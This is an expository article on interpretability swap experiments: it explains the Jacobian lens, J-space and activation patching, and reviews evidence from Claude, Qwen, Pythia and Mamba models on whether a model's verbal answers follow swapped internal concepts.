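# Do the verbal reports of small language models follow swapped internal answers?

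## Answers inside a language model: how they are read and replaced

A swap experiment tests whether a particular representation inside a language model influences what the model says. Suppose a prompt tells a model to think of a country and then name it in a single word, and the model is about to answer "Canada". Researchers find the part of the model's internal activity that represents Canada, replace it with the part that represents Brazil, and let the computation continue. If the model then answers "Brazil", the representation influenced the answer. If it still answers "Canada", the representation may have had no influence, or the edit may have been too weak or in the wrong place.

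Experiments of this kind go back several years. One version became prominent in July 2026, when Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that it works on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper deals mainly with large commercial models and leaves open whether smaller models have the same internal organisation, a less reliable version of it, or none. Within the week, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* that Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting open models, hosted the method for 12 models and offered ready-made files for 36.

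### Tokens, layers and ranks

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common name such as "Canada" is usually one token, while "photosynthesis" may be several. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

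The work in between happens in layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers), the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the two working parts of a layer: attention moves information from one position to another, and a small network, the MLP, processes what is already at a position. Neither erases the vector and starts afresh. Each adds an update to it, so that

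new vector = old vector + what the layer writes.

For a sense of scale, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, list the dimensions of Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 2,560 numbers at each position. At the first layer such a vector encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. By the last layer it contains the prediction of the next one, and a fixed matrix extracts that prediction:

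logits = W_U · norm(h_final)

Here h_final is the residual stream after the last layer, norm is a rescaling step, and W_U, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of "Canada" is the inner product of the row for "Canada" with the rescaled vector. The logit is large when these two vectors point in the same direction.

A token's rank is its position when all tokens are ordered by their logits, with 1 the most likely. In a clean run, one without any edit, "Canada" might have rank 1 and "Brazil" rank 14. Researchers then measure how far "Brazil" has climbed after the swap. Some require rank 1 and others accept a place in the top five, and this choice can change the conclusion about a model. Ranks are convenient because logits have different scales in different models. But ranks don't show how far apart tokens are in probability. A token at rank 2 may be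 almost as probable as the top token or have almost no probability.

### Replacing a whole vector, or a part of one

The general name for such edits is activation patching ("activations" are the internal numbers a model computes while it runs). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) focuses on the form in which researchers save activations from a run on one input, then use them to overwrite some of the activations in a later run on a different input.

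*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, gives a worked example. The model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the vector at one layer and one position with the vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves toward "Paris", that vector was sufficient to carry the difference. If the output doesn't change, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere. This negative conclusion is less certain than the positive one, because the vector may well have held the information while another position held a second copy. Since a single patch is weak evidence, researchers normally test many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

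In the country example, a whole-vector patch would replace the vector at one point in the Canada run with the vector from the same point in a run where the model is about to say "Brazil". Late in the model, this is bound to reproduce the other run's answer, because the final vector at the last position determines all the logits. Patching earlier is more informative, but the pasted vector still brings everything with it, including traces of the other prompt's wording and grammar. A whole-vector patch can therefore show where the difference between two answers is located, but not which part of the vector made the difference.

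The narrower form of patching changes only the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions. It works because many concepts behave approximately like directions in the space of activations. The further a vector extends along the direction for Canada, for example, the more strongly Canada is present. Researchers measure that extent, remove it, and add a corresponding amount along the direction for Brazil. The part of the vector at right angles to both directions stays the same. Researchers use different formulas to calculate the corresponding amount, and these can give different results.

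Researchers usually make the edit at every token position and across a band of middle layers, because a later layer could otherwise restore Canada from information that the edit missed. They choose the width of the band partly by trial. Wang and Reid used the middle half of each model. Lin and Chanin noticed that it was easy to overdo a swap on smaller models, and that they had to select fewer layers to get the result they wanted. They made this remark informally while building a demonstration and gave no figures, but it is a reason not to use a large model's settings unchanged on a small one.

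In swap experiments, the source is the concept being removed (Canada) and the target is the concept that replaces it (Brazil). *PatchLens* uses "source" in nearly the opposite sense, for the run that supplies the new vector.

Patching descends from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Researchers set this variable to the value it would have had under a different cause and observe how the outcome changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) cites Pearl (2001) and Vig and colleagues (2020) for this background, and Meng and colleagues (2022) for causal tracing, a variant that corrupts the input with noise. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes how researchers used causal tracing to locate factual associations in GPT models, and patching to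 find the circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model, uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence. It also repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's caution that a successful patch is evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up, not a full explanation of the model's algorithm.

### The logit lens

Unlike a whole-vector patch, a swap along directions requires a direction for Canada. Researchers can get one from tools called lenses, which were built to read vectors but also provide directions for editing them.

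The simplest is the logit lens. It takes the residual stream at some middle layer and applies the final step to it directly, as if all the remaining layers had nothing to add:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The output is a ranked list of words for a vector taken before the model finished computing its answer. The direction for "Canada" is then its row in W_U, which is the same at every layer.

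The logit lens is limited by using the same final step at every layer. Layers add information but also change how it is encoded, so the final step can decode a vector from early in the model incorrectly. *J-Space* gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", and to continue it sensibly the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In the lower layers, the logit lens gives "been", "not" and "a". Words like "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

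One remedy is the tuned lens, which trains a separate correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's eventual output. This is the wrong target for finding intermediate steps. For a prompt whose intermediate step is the planet Mars and whose answer is "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens gave "red" in place of Mars from early on.

### The Jacobian lens, step by step

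The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects the logit lens differently. It estimates how the rest of the model would typically transform a vector and applies that estimate before the final step.

Take the vector h at layer ℓ and position t in some text. Raise one of its numbers by a tiny amount and let the rest of the model run. The numbers in the final residual stream shift slightly, at position t and at later positions t′. (Earlier positions can't change, because in these models information flows only forward through the text.) Repeat this for every number in h, and record how fast each output number changes with each input number. The resulting table of rates is the Jacobian:

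∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

For Pythia-2.8B the table would have 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, or about 6.6 million entries. In practice, software computes it one row at a time, working backwards from the output. If δ is a small change to h, the Jacobian times δ is approximately the change in the final vector. This estimate holds only near the h where the Jacobian was computed, because the model is nonlinear.

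The next step is to average these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over many texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward

Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, from text like that used in training. The exact number doesn't seem critical. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens made with ten sequences already beat both older lenses, and more data brought modest gains. For that model they also took the derivatives only up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last could add noise to the readouts.

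The result is one matrix per layer. To read a vector, multiply by that matrix and then apply the usual final step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

The logit lens is the J-lens with J_ℓ replaced by the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. On the spider prompt in Gemma, the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24, before the logit lens shows anything useful. At layer 25, the J-lens shifts to "legs" and "claws". This is a single prompt, but Gurnee and colleagues found the same advantage across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. They add that the logit lens captures much of the same structure in the layers where it works.

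The directions for editing are the rows of the product W_U J_ℓ, called the J-lens vectors, with one for each token. Before the rescaling step, the lens's score for "Canada" is the inner product of h with the J-lens vector for "Canada". The same vector is the direction in which a small change to h raises the logit of "Canada" fastest, on average over texts and over present and later positions. J-lens vectors differ from layer to layer, unlike the rows of W_U.

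### What the averaging does

A Jacobian computed from a single text mixes a concept's general effect on the model's output with effects specific to that text. In general, activity along the Canada direction makes the model more likely to output "Canada" if the occasion arises. In a passage about capitals, the same activity might also push the model toward "Ottawa", and in a passage about winter sports, toward "hockey". When the Jacobian is averaged over a thousand unrelated texts, these text-specific effects largely cancel because they point in different directions, but the push toward "Canada" remains because it recurs across texts.

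Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise. For a direction v of length one, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

‖J_ℓ · v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first, a(v), is the average size of the effect that a push along v has on the final layer. The other two lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. A direction with a large effect that changes with every text has a ρ_c near zero and barely appears in the lens. Their example of a context that changes how a model has to treat a concept is a prompt announcing that today is opposite day.

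The average Jacobian may still describe a particular run poorly, because it need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. Ostrow and colleagues show large discrepancies in four open models. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove that if activations followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the model's future final-layer vectors. Ostrow and colleagues reply that activations are known to be far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues do allow for the resulting error. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, they find that both this error and the error from curvature grow with distance from the output, which would explain why J-lens readouts in early layers are mostly noise.

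A second finding by Yan and colleagues is more directly relevant to swaps. A small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect in the average, and many of those pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour, especially in later layers. So a J-lens vector is in good part a direction for saying the word very soon, which is when the model has to say it in the country experiment.

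The J-lens may not edit answers as well as it reads them, because it is derived from infinitesimal changes and a swap makes a large one. Wang and Reid therefore treat success at reading and success at editing as separate empirical questions. In Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues report that swaps along J-lens directions flipped answers substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions, at all three model sizes they tried.

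### J-space

Despite its name, J-space is neither a compartment of the model nor a flat slice through the space of vectors, such as a plane through the origin. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and together they may well span the whole residual stream. If they do, defining J-space as every possible combination of J-lens vectors would include every activation, so the term would not distinguish some activations from others.

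Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the combinations. A vector belongs to J-space if it is a sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. To choose this limit, they added J-lens vectors one by one to reconstruct an activation and stopped when the next one helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, this happened at around 25 vectors.

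Each choice of 25 vectors gives a cone, and J-space is the union of all these cones. Unlike a linear subspace, J-space does not always contain the sum of two of its members or the negative of one. The sum of two members, each built from its own 25 words, may need 50 words, and the negative of the Canada vector is generally outside J-space. A single matrix therefore can't project a vector onto J-space, so a search procedure is used to find approximately the nearest combination.

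The part of an activation that lies in J-space accounts for at most about 10 percent of the variance, beyond what random directions would explain. It may still matter, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can account for arbitrarily much or arbitrarily little of the variance.

Exchanging Canada for Brazil takes only two J-lens vectors at each layer, and it doesn't depend on whether the rest of J-space forms anything coherent. Both names must be single tokens, because a word that the model splits into pieces has no J-lens vector of its own. In Sonnet 4.5, for instance, "blackmail" shows up as "black".

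### Three things called a verbal report

After a swap the model says something, and the literature tends to call that a report. The word covers at least three different results.

The first test is naming. When the model is about to say "Canada", researchers swap its internal answer for Brazil and check whether "Brazil" now ranks high. The word they score names the concept they swapped in. Wang and Reid call this test "verbal report" and count it as a success if the new word ranks in the top five.

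In the second, researchers edit a concept that the model never states and score an answer that depends on it. Wang and Reid give the example of a prompt that implies Brazil without naming it and asks for the country's language. Researchers replace Brazil with Mexico and check whether the model answers "Spanish". Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the unstated concept of a spider with that of an ant, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

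The third is self-report, a statement by the model about its own internal state. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked what, if anything, it detected. When they added the J-lens vector for lightning, the model reported lightning.

Naming is the easiest test to pass, because J-lens vectors are by definition directions that make the model more likely to say a word. At the final layer, J_ℓ is the identity, so the J-lens vector for "Brazil" is that word's row w in W_U. Ignoring the rescaling step, adding c times w to the residual stream raises the logit of "Brazil" by c‖w‖², so any model would pass there. In the middle layers, success is not automatic because many layers still have to act on the edit, but it is still expected from how the vectors are defined. Gurnee and colleagues make this point before presenting their own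 naming results. A failure is more surprising, and so more informative, provided the lens was good and the edit strong enough.

An answer that follows from the edited concept is harder to explain away. The Mexico vector is defined without reference to Spanish, so later layers apparently have to take the new country and look up its language. One objection is that the vectors overlap, so the one for ant also contains a little of "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself at different depths. At the median, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, which should not happen if it worked only through the part of the answer it contained. Even so, the answer "6" is a claim about ants and does not describe the altered internal state the model used to produce it.

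That difference is easy to miss when the model names a country, because the prompt says "think of a country" and "Brazil" then sounds like a report of a thought. Gurnee and colleagues read it roughly that way, and conclude that the contents of the model's workspace (their term for the role that J-space plays) determine its verbal report. But the same output would appear if the edit had only made "Brazil" the most likely next word and there was no earlier choice to report. Telling these explanations apart requires a case in which the state and the next word can differ. The lightning experiment is a step in that direction, since the injected word appeared where the prompt called for a report and not earlier in the reply.

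Another of their experiments shows that an edit can change only part of the model's internal state. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in, for example, Spanish, and replaced its representation of Spanish with that of French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said "French", but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The swap changed the model's answer but not whatever governed the language it wrote in. If "French" was a report on an internal state, it was accurate about the small part that the researchers had edited and wrong about the rest.

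A small model may fail to answer "Spanish" after a swap because the swap did not work, or because the model cannot work out the language of an implied country even without a swap. Wang and Reid so record separately how often a model gets the original answer right in a clean run. Naming does not require inferring a language from an implied country, and a self-report requires a different skill, which is following an unusual instruction about one's own activations. A small model's success rate at naming and a large model's at two-step answers therefore do not measure the same ability at two model sizes.

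## Claude Sonnet 4.5: replacing the item the model was about to name

In the original naming test, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and then name it in one word. They used fourteen categories, including languages, countries and animals. The prompt didn't specify an item, so they first had to run the model without intervention to find out which item to replace.

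Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at the token just before the name. For sports, this token was a colon. "Soccer" stood out in the lens there, and the model then answered "Soccer". The researchers number layers from 0 to 100 by depth and place the model's workspace between about 38 and 92. They show "Soccer" at the last layer in that range, with little of the model left to run.

They also checked whether the lens tracks the model's less likely answers. For ten candidates in each category, they compared the order of the lens scores with the order of the final logits using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was typically high and rose toward the end of the workspace. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because the lens approaches the model's own final step as fewer layers remain.

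### From Soccer to Rugby

A high correlation doesn't show that the activity in the lens produces the answer. The activity might only track the answer, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The swap tests whether the activity affects the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues chose the new item at random from the same category, but excluded the model's ten most likely outputs in the clean run. Without this rule, a runner-up such as "Tennis" might reach first place merely because the edit had weakened "Soccer", and the swap would still count as a success. In their main example, the new item was rugby.

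The edit itself takes two steps. At every token position, they subtracted the part of the residual stream that lies along the J-lens vector for "Soccer". They then added a part of equal size along the vector for "Rugby":

h′ = h − s · u_Soccer + s · u_Rugby

u_Soccer and u_Rugby are the two J-lens vectors scaled to length one, and s is how far h extends along u_Soccer. If s is 8, the edit removes 8 units of Soccer and adds 8 units of Rugby. The rest of the vector, which should include most of what the model has computed about the prompt, is unchanged. The later layers then run on the edited vectors, and the model answers "Rugby". The paper's methods section gives a different formula for swaps, and it is unclear which one produced the naming results.

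Random swaps across the fourteen categories also reliably moved the new item toward the top of the output ranking. Anthropic argues that if J-space only recorded an answer determined elsewhere, editing it would have left the answer at "soccer", and that the model must therefore get its answer from J-space.

The first half of that argument is sound, since activity along these directions clearly can change the answer. The swap doesn't fully support the second half. A strong Rugby signal is enough to produce "Rugby", but the edit removes Soccer and adds Rugby at the same time, so it can't show whether the model needed the Soccer vector to say "Soccer". It also can't show when the model made its choice, because the edit covers every position in the prompt.

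Another experiment in the paper comes closer to answering both questions, because Gurnee and colleagues removed a vector without replacing it. They wrote sentences that imply a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the implied country or to name a different one. They kept the 63 items on which the unedited model did both reliably.

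Removing the vector for the implied concept in the late part of the workspace (layers 75 to 92) made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. After the same removal in the early part (layers 38 to 54), the model could still name France almost as well as before, but it failed about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. Removing the vector for another concept from the same category had a significantly smaller effect on avoidance.

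An early representation of France has some effect, but naming France hardly depends on it. Naming depends on the late vectors, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as the intention to output a particular word. This favours reading the Rugby swap as a change to what the model is about to say, and perhaps not to any earlier thought. Early vectors may matter more in the Rugby case, though, because a prompt that only asks for a sport gives the model no clues for recovering a lost representation, whereas a model that loses an early representation of France can work it out again from the croissants.

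### Splitting a concept into two parts

The Rugby swap also leaves open whether J-lens vectors are special. The model might represent rugby along other directions too, and swapping along those might change the answer just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the residual stream just before the response, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The resulting vector for rugby represents whatever distinguishes it from other topics.

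They then looked for the combination of 16 J-lens vectors, with no negative weights, that came closest to this concept vector. That combination is the J-space part, and what is left of the concept vector is the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance. They repeated the naming test with each part in place of the J-lens vectors, after rescaling all the edits to the same size. They counted a success when the target reached the top five.

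| What the swap used | Targets that reached the top five |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 88% |
| The J-space parts of the two concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainders | 5% |
| The remainders, with J-lens coordinates held at their clean values | 0% |

The 88 percent is the share of swaps that moved the target word far up the ranking, since every target started outside the top ten. It doesn't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 would say the new word, because a target at rank 4 counts as a success even though three other words are still more likely. About one swap in eight failed in the model on which the researchers report most of their results, so a smaller model that misses some targets may not be fundamentally different.

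The 59 percent result is in some ways more interesting, because the concept vectors come from the model's ordinary state when someone asks about a topic and weren't chosen for their power to make the model say a word. Yet the small part of that state that J-lens vectors can express was usually enough to put the target in the top five. It probably did worse than the pure J-lens vectors because a mixture of sixteen vectors also promotes related words, which compete with the target.

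The 5 percent partly reflects how Gurnee and colleagues split the representation, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the rest of the representation is irrelevant to naming. They sorted the representation by its tendency to produce words, which would itself make the two parts differ in how well they produce words. A search of this kind leaves a remainder at nearly a right angle to every J-lens vector it has used. If "Rugby" is one of the sixteen words for the concept of rugby, as one would expect, then the remainder has almost no average tendency to produce the word "Rugby".

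Still, the low figure wasn't guaranteed, because the lens captures only an average, linear effect. Later layers could have detected rugby in the remainder through a nonlinear route, or through one that operates only when a prompt asks for a name. They rarely did, even though the remainder held over 90 percent of the variance.

The zero comes from a further check on those rare successes. Later layers might have recovered the concept from the remainder and written it back into J-space, where it then produced the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their clean-run values at every position and layer, and the effect disappeared. They conclude that even the remainder's small influence passes through J-space. But at the end of the model, a word's J-lens vector is the same direction that sets its logit. If the restriction extended that far, it held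 the score for "Rugby" close to its clean value, so the target could hardly have climbed and the set-up alone would nearly guarantee the zero.

Because the two parts were rescaled to equal size, these percentages show which direction has more effect for a given amount of change, but not how much each part contributes in an unedited run. If variance here means squared length, the J-space part is naturally about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector and the remainder is nearly as long as the whole, so the rescaling enlarged the J-space part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The remainder's weaker effect probably isn't due only to how strongly it was applied, however, because in the paper's separate test with implanted thoughts it produced few reports even at several times the strength.

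### Whether success is built in

A familiar objection applies to all these results. J-lens vectors promote words by definition, as Gurnee and colleagues concede, so editing along them should change the words that come out. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) mention the same fact in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the paper, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They count reportability among the parallels between J-space and the human workspace, but note that it is what J-space "was built to capture".

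The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel treats this as a fatal flaw. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), he calls what the J-lens measures "smeared reportability", because it averages the model's tendency to produce words over many contexts. He argues that experimenters test a theory of consciousness by comparing the contents it predicts are conscious with the contents they infer are conscious from reports. If the predictions and the inferences both derive from the same capacity to report, they will always match, and no experiment can refute the theory. Hoel calls this "strict dependency".

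Hoel finds support in the logit lens, which measures readiness for output even more directly and which Gurnee and colleagues say recovers much of the same structure. He also considers a possible defence: if the workspace were only reportability, one would expect it to include the final layers, where readouts match the output best, yet Gurnee and colleagues exclude those layers. Hoel answers that they drew the boundary precisely where the readouts begin to match the output. They acknowledge that this judgement was somewhat post hoc, and that they have no principled definition of the difference between a workspace representation and one that merely drives the next word.

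Hoel criticizes the case for consciousness in language models, and Gurnee and colleagues say their experiments bear on consciousness only in a functional sense. Hoel doesn't discuss the naming swap, but a weaker form of his argument applies to it. The lens is defined by effects on the model's words, so a successful swap is poor evidence for anything beyond those effects. The test result can still differ from what the lens predicts, because the model's later layers could cancel so large an edit or respond to it in an unexpected way. In about 12 percent of Sonnet's trials, the target didn't reach the top five. The claim that swaps change answers can therefore be refuted, even if a success is unremarkable.

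Gurnee and colleagues' paper already includes an experiment that addresses Hoel's objection, in which they edit concepts that the model never says. In 50 two-hop prompts like the one about the spider's legs, they replaced the unstated concept with a random alternative from the same category. In 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5, the answer that follows from the new concept became the model's most likely output. This criterion is stricter than requiring the answer to be among the top five outputs, and the scored word isn't the one whose vector they inserted.

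The researchers also repeated the split into two parts on 90 two-hop prompts, building each concept's representation from prompts that imply it in different ways, again without the lens. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer to the expected one in 61 percent of trials, about the same as the 60 percent for plain J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainders did so in 28 percent of trials, and in 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their clean values. That restriction is much more informative here than in the naming test. In a prompt whose unstated concept is China, it fixes the coordinates for China and related words but leaves the model free to give any answer, so it did not guarantee the fall from 28 to 6 percent. The 28 percent result also shows that the remainder can influence answers more in a reasoning task than the naming test suggests.

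In a third set of trials, Gurnee and colleagues used the same swap for several questions. When they replaced France with China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, the model answered for China each time. Across four categories, with four functions in each, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. The swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, but in none of 48 for number words at normal strength. Failures tended to occur when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector before the swap. This is a reason to expect swaps to work comparatively well on naming, since a word the model is about to say should be strongly present, at least in the later layers.

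Hoel might not accept this as a reply, because he asks how reportability could fail to involve reasoning and generalisation. That seems hasty, since a direction that makes a model more likely to say "China" need not make it answer "Beijing" when the prompt asks for a capital. For Sonnet 4.5, the two-hop results are good evidence that J-lens vectors do more than promote their own words, but they don't strengthen the naming result itself. The objection still applies in full to another model tested only on naming, because the evidence that answers it comes from a different test, run on Sonnet 4.5.

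### Nanda's replication on an open model

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote an early independent review of the paper, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026). Anthropic asked him for the review and sent him a draft before publication. He is enthusiastic about the paper's central scientific claim, which he takes to be that models have a "cognitive space" where they store intermediate results. He considers J-space a useful approximation to this space, but not a canonical one. He is less convinced by the finer details and takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace.

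Nanda finds the experiments on unstated concepts most persuasive. He considers an alternative explanation for them, in which a model gets "Paris" by adding a general direction for "Frenchness" to another for "is a capital city", without having to identify France as an intermediate step. He thinks this is unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, given Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of intermediate swaps with answer swaps. If both concepts were just expressions of Frenchness, the two swaps should have worked about equally well in the same layers, but they did not.

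Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. They computed the lens from 25 texts of 128 tokens each, leaving out the first four tokens of each text because their vectors were unusually large. Nanda writes that they replicated the core claims, but his list of individual results is more mixed.

For the naming swap, he reports a "weak but positive causal effect" and gives no success rate. The effect is in the same direction as in Sonnet 4.5, but without a rate, readers can't tell how far the open model falls short of 88 percent. Tests with multilingual prompts and with misspelled words replicated. He judges that a word association test also replicated, although its scores looked poor because his dataset accepted only one correct answer per item. Asking the model to hold a concept in mind had moderate success.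 The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and he attributes this to possible mistakes in the replication or to a less capable model.

The two-hop result poses the biggest problem for the reply to the circularity objection. Swapping the intermediate concept seemed to have a weak effect, and swapping the answer directly consistently worked better. On these prompts, the France vector may have worked only because it resembles the Paris vector. Nanda suspects that his prompts are the problem, because the questions Qwen could answer may have been too easy, with many pairs like France and Paris that are related in a simple linear way. That is plausible, but there is still no evidence in Qwen like the evidence that rules out the resemblance explanation in Sonnet 4.5.

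Nanda also gives a reason to expect swaps to be more fragile than readouts. The average Jacobian yields a noisy direction even for concepts it captures. Someone reading the lens's list of words can ignore some noise, but a swap writes the noise into the model along with the concept. The swap may also remove only a fraction of the original concept, and strengthening the edit to compensate adds more noise. These problems don't depend on model size itself, though they could be worse in a model whose concepts match single tokens less well.

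Choosing which layers to edit is another difficulty when moving to a new model. Gurnee and colleagues set their boundaries partly by comparing J-lens vectors across layers, to see whether words that lie close together at one layer also do so at another. In Sonnet 4.5, this comparison divides the layers into an early block, a long middle block and a short late one. They add that the transitions between blocks are more gradual in some models, and look sharper than they are when only some of the layers are sampled. Nanda found similar but less clean blocks in Qwen, with two or three overlapping bands where Sonnet has a single middle block. Hoel sees no sharp three-part structure in another person's analysis of several open models, though he is reluctant to rely on it because it is neither his own work nor an exact replication. If the middle block is hard to locate in other models, a swap that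 fails there may have been made in the wrong layers.

### Other Claude models and smaller ones

The naming rates of 88, 59 and 5 percent are for Sonnet 4.5, the paper's default model. Gurnee and colleagues corroborated key results on Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and on Opus 4.5. Of the tests that compare all three models, the two-hop test is closest to the naming test. The swap succeeded in 54 percent of two-hop trials on Haiku and 70 percent on both Sonnet and Opus.

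This is weak evidence for an effect of model size. If each of the 50 prompts counts once, Haiku trails by only eight prompts, and Opus does no better than Sonnet. Haiku could also do worse on two-hop prompts because they demand more reasoning, even if its naming swaps worked just as well.

Other experiments in the paper also suggest differences between models. When the researchers asked models to keep a concept in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. When they suppressed the strongest J-lens directions while a model described its experience, Haiku's text lost coherence before its tone changed, but the larger models stayed coherent.

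All of these are large production models, and the paper's limitations section leaves smaller ones as an open question. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know how early in training the workspace forms, or whether it forms gradually or abruptly.

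## Pythia and Mamba models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: three ways to compute a swap

The naming swap can work on models much smaller than Claude. Wang and Reid repeated the test on four models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. On two of them, one version of the swap put the target in the top five in every trial. Another version succeeded in 61 percent of the same trials on one of these models and 20 percent on the other. A small model's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula the researchers used.

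One of the four models, Pythia-2.8B, is a transformer, like most language models. The others, Mamba-1 (2.8 billion parameters), Mamba-2 (2.7 billion) and Mamba-3 (1.5 billion), have a residual stream but no attention. Instead, each Mamba layer keeps a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that it updates at every token by fading the old contents and mixing in the new input. The layer can't access earlier tokens, so this state must hold whatever it will need from them. For comparison, Wang and Reid also tested Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers that has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

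In Mamba models, a swap can therefore be made in either the residual stream or the state. Wang and Reid fitted the usual J-lens for the residual stream. They fitted a second one for the state in the same way, by averaging how small changes in the state affect the final residual stream. Each word has one direction in the residual stream and another in the state, and the same three formulas apply to both.

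### How far to move the vector

Let x be the vector to edit, and let a and b be the J-lens vectors of the source and the target, each scaled to length one. Projection transfer is the edit from the Soccer and Rugby example, with x·a for how far x extends along the source direction:

x′ = x + (x·a)(b − a)

Sign-guarded transfer, which Wang and Reid propose, differs only in ignoring the sign of x·a:

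x′ = x + |x·a|(b − a)

Coordinate exchange looks less similar:

x′ = x + V(P − I)V⁺x

V is the matrix with a and b as its columns. Its pseudoinverse V⁺ finds two coordinates, c_a and c_b, such that c_a times a plus c_b times b comes as close as possible to x. P swaps the two coordinates and I leaves them alone, so the formula takes out the old combination and puts in the swapped one. Multiplied out, it becomes

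x′ = x + (c_a − c_b)(b − a)

All three formulas therefore move x along the same line, b − a, and differ only in how far they move it and whether they move it forwards or backwards.

Coordinate exchange is the other formula in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which appears in its methods section. Wang and Reid point out that the paper describes both formulas. They don't assume that every published swap used the same one, and they state which formula they used for each of their own results.

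A two-dimensional example shows how the results differ. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap somewhat, as the vectors for two countries might. Then b − a = (−0.4, 0.8). If x = (2, 0.4), then x·a = 2, so both kinds of transfer add 2(b − a) to x, which gives (1.2, 2.0). Exchange writes x as 1.7a + 0.5b and swaps the two coefficients, which gives 0.5a + 1.7b = (1.52, 1.36).

If x = (−2, 1), x·a is −2. Because this is negative, projection transfer adds some of the source and removes some of the target, the opposite of what a swap should do. The result is (−1.2, −0.6), which is further from the target than x was. Sign-guarded transfer gives (−2.8, 2.6).

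| Starting vector and edit | Result | Extent along source | Extent along target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.4), no edit | (2, 0.4) | 2 | 1.52 |
| Either transfer | (1.2, 2.0) | 1.2 | 2.32 |
| Coordinate exchange | (1.52, 1.36) | 1.52 | 2 |
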